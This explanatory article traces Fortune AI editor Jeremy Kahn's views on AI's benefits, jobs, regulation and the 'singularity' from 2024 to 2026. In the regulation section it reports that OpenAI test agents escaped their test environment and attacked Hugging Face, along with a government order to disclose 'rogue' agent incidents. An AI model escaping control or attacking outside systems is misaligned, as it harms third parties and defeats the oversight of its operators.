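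Most of the episodes Fortune lists from 20 July to 11 November last between 20 and 40 minutes. Their subjects include a wrongful-death lawsuit against OpenAI, Europe's difficulty keeping up with American AI, and hundreds of mathematical proofs that OpenAI had published. The shortest, at 13 minutes, is about Jensen Huang, whom the board of the chipmaker Nvidia had just forced to resign as chief executive. Kahn doesn't appear every week. According to Fortune, Nolan presented the 10 August show with Emily Forlini, another of the magazine's AI reporters.

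Kahn remains Fortune's AI editor and still writes long features. *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), published on 21 November, examines technology leaders' claims that AI has begun to drive change faster than people can keep up. Fortune (2026) scheduled the sixth annual Brainstorm AI for 7 and 8 December in San Francisco, with the theme "AI eats the world".

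## What has he said about AI's benefits and risks?

Kahn describes himself as an optimist about AI, but his optimism depends on companies designing the technology carefully and governments regulating it. His main hopes and fears have stayed much the same since *Mastering AI* came out in July 2024, but he has grown less certain about AI's effect on jobs, and in 2026 he began to write more urgently about safety.

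### The case in *Mastering AI*

In the book's introduction, Kahn expects AI to speed up economic growth, give every student a personal tutor and help scientists find new cures. He ranks it with writing, metal smelting and electricity, because it could help people invent much of what comes later. He argues that it is spreading faster than earlier technologies did, which leaves less time to decide how to govern it. He also thinks AI will worsen social isolation and distrust of the media, both of which earlier technologies had already encouraged.

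In his newsletter on publication day, Kahn separated the dangers of existing AI from those of future systems. He wrote that existing AI could already weaken memory and critical thinking, lower wages, concentrate corporate power and increase fraud and misinformation. Existential risk, the risk that very capable AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster, would come from a future superintelligence. He called the chance "remote—but not completely nonexistent" and thought it deserved some work, as long as that didn't crowd out the more immediate problems. He gave no number, and "remote" could mean one chance in a hundred or one in a million, which would justify very different amounts of effort.

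Kahn thinks people pay too little attention to what AI may do to their minds. On The Minor Consult in 2025, he said that writing makes people better thinkers because they have to put their ideas in order, so a student who leaves the writing to a chatbot may lose the ability both to write and to think well. He suggested that students learn the material at home, perhaps with an AI tutor, and do their writing and problem sets in class. For working adults, he pointed to aviation. Pilots who rely on autopilot lose some of their ability to fly by hand, so airlines put them through simulated emergencies at least once a year. NASA goes further and slips errors into astronauts' training to see whether they notice.

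He has also become warier of AI companions. The book's introduction says they might relieve loneliness but warns that people's social skills could waste away. In 2025 he called some companies' marketing of chatbots as a cure for loneliness "a little bit disturbing". He said a chatbot has no needs of its own and usually tries to please, so an anxious person may come to prefer it to people who might disagree.

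The book's most important recommendation is to keep human judgement and empathy at the centre of decisions with serious consequences, such as those about policing, war, loans and welfare. Kahn defines empathy as one person's understanding of another, "born of lived experience", and thinks AI is unlikely ever to have it. He therefore wants people to work with the software throughout a decision instead of just checking its output at the end. He also wants researchers to test how well people perform with AI's help, because most tests compare people against AI. But keeping a person in charge doesn't guarantee empathy, since a loan officer can be prejudiced or in a hurry. His proposal would work best where the person has the time and authority to overrule the software.

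### Copilots, accountants and a robot tax

In the autumn of 2024 Kahn discussed the book on Data Radicals, a podcast from the data-management company Alation. He told the host, Alation's chief executive Satyen Sangani, that he didn't expect mass unemployment. He thought AI could help people who had lost good factory jobs, and now worked in shops or hotels, to return to the middle class.

This depended on copilots, Kahn's term for AI assistants that help with professional tasks without replacing the professional. His example was accounting. The United States had too few accountants, especially for public companies, and some states were considering lower certification standards. Kahn suggested that someone with a two-year degree in bookkeeping could do some of this work with a copilot's help. He believed many other professions were short of people too, so newcomers would fill gaps without displacing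 anyone.

Sangani objected that a bookkeeper with a copilot lacks an experienced auditor's sense of when a set of accounts looks wrong, which takes years of practice to develop. Kahn predicted that developers would eventually be able to train much of this unspoken knowledge into copilots, which could then coach beginners as a senior colleague would. His better answer was to propose testing whether accountants using a copilot actually catch fraud, which a copilot's score on the accounting exam wouldn't show. He wanted the same kind of test in medicine, where he said U.S. regulators sometimes approved AI tools based on old patient data, without proof that they improved patients' health. Still, his plan conflicts with his own worry about lost skills, because a bookkeeper who relies on a copilot from the first day may never learn to spot its mistakes.

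Kahn also wanted to discourage companies from using AI simply to cut staff. He proposed a robot tax on any company that adopted AI, increased its profits and made mass layoffs, all at the same time. A failing company that had to cut jobs to survive would not pay. Sangani doubted that anyone could prove AI had caused a layoff. Kahn said the tax office wouldn't have to, because the law would presume it. He accepted that this was cruder than the formulas some economists had suggested, but thought it would be much easier to apply.

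Sangani also warned that companies might find a way around the rule. After a U.S. law required food makers to label sesame, some added it to their products so they wouldn't have to keep their production lines free of it. Kahn's tax has a similar weakness, because it applies to companies that fire people but not to those that stop hiring.

On The Minor Consult the next year, Kahn said this was happening. Software companies were saying they would hire far fewer coders, especially junior ones. Call centres that had hoped to replace their staff had often changed their minds because customers' problems were too varied. But with copilots, they might need fewer people as they grew. Kahn now expected "creeping automation", in which AI takes over parts of many jobs. He said that earlier technologies had created more jobs than they destroyed in the long run and that AI probably would too. He had also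 heard of people building one-person businesses, using AI for bookkeeping, marketing and coding. But he wasn't sure these gains would make up for the jobs that companies no longer needed.

### Persuasion and war

Sangani asked Kahn how AI might endanger democracy. Kahn worried about fake audio and video, and about how persuasive chatbots can be. If companies let advertisers influence a chatbot's answers, a political party could pay to change what the chatbot tells voters. Kahn wanted rules against such business models, or at least full disclosure of who had paid. He also saw a possible benefit in well-designed chatbots, which his newsletter had suggested could talk people out of conspiracy theories.

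Kahn made a more speculative argument that autonomous weapons could push countries towards total war, in which the whole of society takes part and becomes a target. He reasoned that if both sides sent these weapons to the front instead of soldiers, destroying them would kill few people and so put less pressure on the enemy to stop. An attacker would then look for targets further back, such as political leaders, chip factories and the places where the enemy trains its AI. When Sangani asked whether Israel's campaigns against Hamas and Hezbollah fitted the pattern, Kahn said they weren't quite what he meant, and he named no war that had followed this course.

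### California's SB 1047

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models, on 29 September 2024, shortly before the Alation interview. Kahn called the bill a step in the right direction. He liked its focus on catastrophes and its size threshold, which exempted smaller models. Newsom had objected to that threshold, arguing that a small, specialised model could be just as dangerous.

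Kahn's account of the bill was partly out of date. He said people were upset that individuals at AI companies could face personal and even criminal liability, but the version that reached Newsom contained no criminal penalties. Earlier drafts had required developers to certify some statements under penalty of perjury, but legislators removed that requirement in August and relied mainly on civil suits by the state's attorney general. The safety duties fell on a model's developer, which would nearly always have been a company because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

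He also said that many provisions would take effect only after an incident causing more than $500 million in damage. That figure was part of the bill's definition of "critical harm". Before training a model, developers would have needed a written safety plan and a way to shut the model down.

Kahn thought the bill left two questions open. The first concerned businesses that fine-tune a model, or train someone else's model further for their own use. He thought it unfair to hold them liable for a fault in the original, but the final bill had largely dealt with this by making them responsible for a fine-tuned model only if the extra training cost more than $10 million. The second concerned open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download and alter, and who feared liability for changes they couldn't control. Their objection was stronger because their duties did extend to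 altered copies, although the bill required only reasonable care.

Kahn himself objected mainly to California acting alone. He didn't want companies to face fifty different state laws. He preferred a federal law that set out general principles and left the details to an agency, which could revise its rules without going back to Congress. He also admired the European Union's AI Act for basing its requirements on how risky each use of AI is, though he conceded that it might burden small businesses too heavily.

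He predicted that a Trump administration would regulate AI very little and might instead fund a race against China to build human-level AI, or AGI.

### Standards backed by law

In 2025 Kahn set out a lighter form of regulation on The Minor Consult. The AI industry would agree on safety tests, and the law would ban the sale of any product that hadn't passed them. He argued that regulation need not hold back innovation. Businesses kept telling him they were nervous about AI's risks, so he thought common standards could persuade more of them to buy it. He had made a similar point in 2018, when he treated explainability as a condition for selling AI to banks and hospitals.

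Kahn also cited outsiders' failure to reproduce some AI companies' published results as a reason to be cautious about letting companies write the tests. In July 2026 he examined a related proposal from Demis Hassabis of DeepMind in an article headlined "A FINRA for AI?" FINRA is the private body that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under government supervision. In the headline, Fortune described the idea as increasingly popular but asked whether it was any good.

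Kahn also admitted on the podcast that he had not foreseen how quickly Chinese companies would catch up with Western ones in the year after the book appeared. DeepSeek, Alibaba and others had built reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps. Their models needed relatively little computing power, which made advanced AI cheaper for companies around the world. The models also created a political problem, because the U.S. government was pressing other countries not to use them. Kahn wrote an afterword for the paperback to cover such developments.

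### Regulation in 2026

By July 2026 the Trump administration was restricting AI more than Kahn had expected. It had imposed export controls on two Anthropic models and lifted them about two weeks later. In *Fable and Mythos are back*, Kahn argued that the government was in effect licensing the most advanced models while denying it, and that officials seemed to be making up the rules as they went. The Financial Times had reported that voluntary standards might follow, but Kahn thought the controls had already done damage because customers had learned that they could lose access to an American model overnight.

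Some of those customers were looking at open-source models, which they could run on their own systems, but the most capable ones were Chinese. Using them could hurt a Western company's reputation, and Washington might ban them. Kahn was sceptical of a cybersecurity firm's finding that one Chinese model had equalled Anthropic's Mythos. Judging by what the researchers had said, the Chinese model could find many of the same software flaws as Mythos, but so could several other public models.

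Later that month OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, Kahn and Forlini (2026) called the disclosure "terrifying". Kahn's September article, *OpenAI's reports into its agents' attack on Hugging Face holds lessons* (2026), listed questions that the official accounts had left open, including why OpenAI had limited what outside investigators could examine. He called it "imperative" to have a regulator that could investigate such incidents and force companies to hand over evidence. He also advised other businesses to control what their agents can reach and to monitor their networks.

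This went further than his 2025 proposal to ban the sale of untested products, which would not have covered the attack because OpenAI was still testing the agents. The incident also does not fit the distinction he made in 2024 between the harms of existing AI and a remote danger from superintelligence, because the agents were not superintelligent but had escaped their operator's control. When he told Sangani in 2024 how an agent might misread its instructions, he gave the example of one that booked first-class flights to Rome and a $1,000-a-night hotel.

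Kahn has since defended regulation, though not every form of it. In August, *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a "DMV for AI"* (Kahn, 2026) addressed the charge that Anthropic wanted strict rules because its smaller rivals couldn't afford to follow them. Sacks, an investor and former Trump adviser, calls this regulatory capture. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to propose rules that exempt smaller companies. Kahn argued that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to capture and that many industries do well under safety rules.

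He was less keen on strict liability, which makes a company pay for harm even if it took every precaution. In his October article *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, Kahn (2026) compared it with laws on keeping a tiger. He warned that strict liability might not work, could discourage open-source development and might push AI companies into competing with their own customers. He had reported the same open-source objection to SB 1047, and it applies more strongly here because taking reasonable care would no longer protect a developer.

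The same issue reported that the White House had ordered leading AI companies to disclose incidents involving "rogue" agents. Kahn called this the closest the administration had come to requiring anything of the companies. His 2024 forecast was therefore right about the administration's dislike of formal rules, but he did not foresee how much it would intervene without them.

### "Welcome to the singularity"

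The title of Kahn's November 2026 feature refers to the singularity, the point at which AI-driven change outpaces people. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the founders of the payments company Stripe were among those who claimed it had begun. Kahn himself wrote that "there does seem to be something happening here" but treated the label as a matter of interpretation. He was sure only that change was accelerating and that AI was helping to cause it.

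Kahn's business evidence was mixed. New sign-ups at Stripe had risen 50% in a year, and its newest customers were earning more than the previous year's customers had at the same stage. His colleague Estrada pointed out in her summary of the feature, *AI is moving fast. Can companies keep up?* (2026), that such figures don't show how much of the growth AI had caused. She also noted that Kahn cited a McKinsey survey in which only about 37% of respondents said AI had increased their organisation's earnings, usually only slightly.

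Kahn also reported that the number of one-person firms had risen 20% since 2025, while the formation of larger firms had stayed roughly flat. This supports what he said in 2025 about people starting businesses with AI's help. But one-person firms employ only their owners, so the increase doesn't ease his doubts about jobs.

The feature is harder to reconcile with two of his statements from 2024. He told Sangani that he didn't expect AGI within five years, partly because AI needs far more examples than a person does to learn something. He also expected progress to be gradual, like the slow improvement of driver assistance in cars, whereas the feature describes "extraordinary acceleration". His AGI forecast runs to 2029, so it could still prove right.

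The other statement is in the book's introduction, where Kahn wrote that AI is excellent at imitating understanding, thought and creativity, but in most cases is "incapable of the thing itself—and probably always will be". Mathematics is now a difficult case for that view. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model, addressing more than 370 open problems. A proof's validity doesn't depend on what produced it, and a model can't simply copy a solution that nobody has found before. His claim about empathy is different because he ties empathy to lived experience, which proofs can't supply. He reported that researchers disagree about whether AI might become conscious.

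Kahn wrote that the papers had left mathematicians shaken, and that some questioned the point of continuing to work. Others told him there was still plenty for people to do, because understanding what the model had proved could take years.
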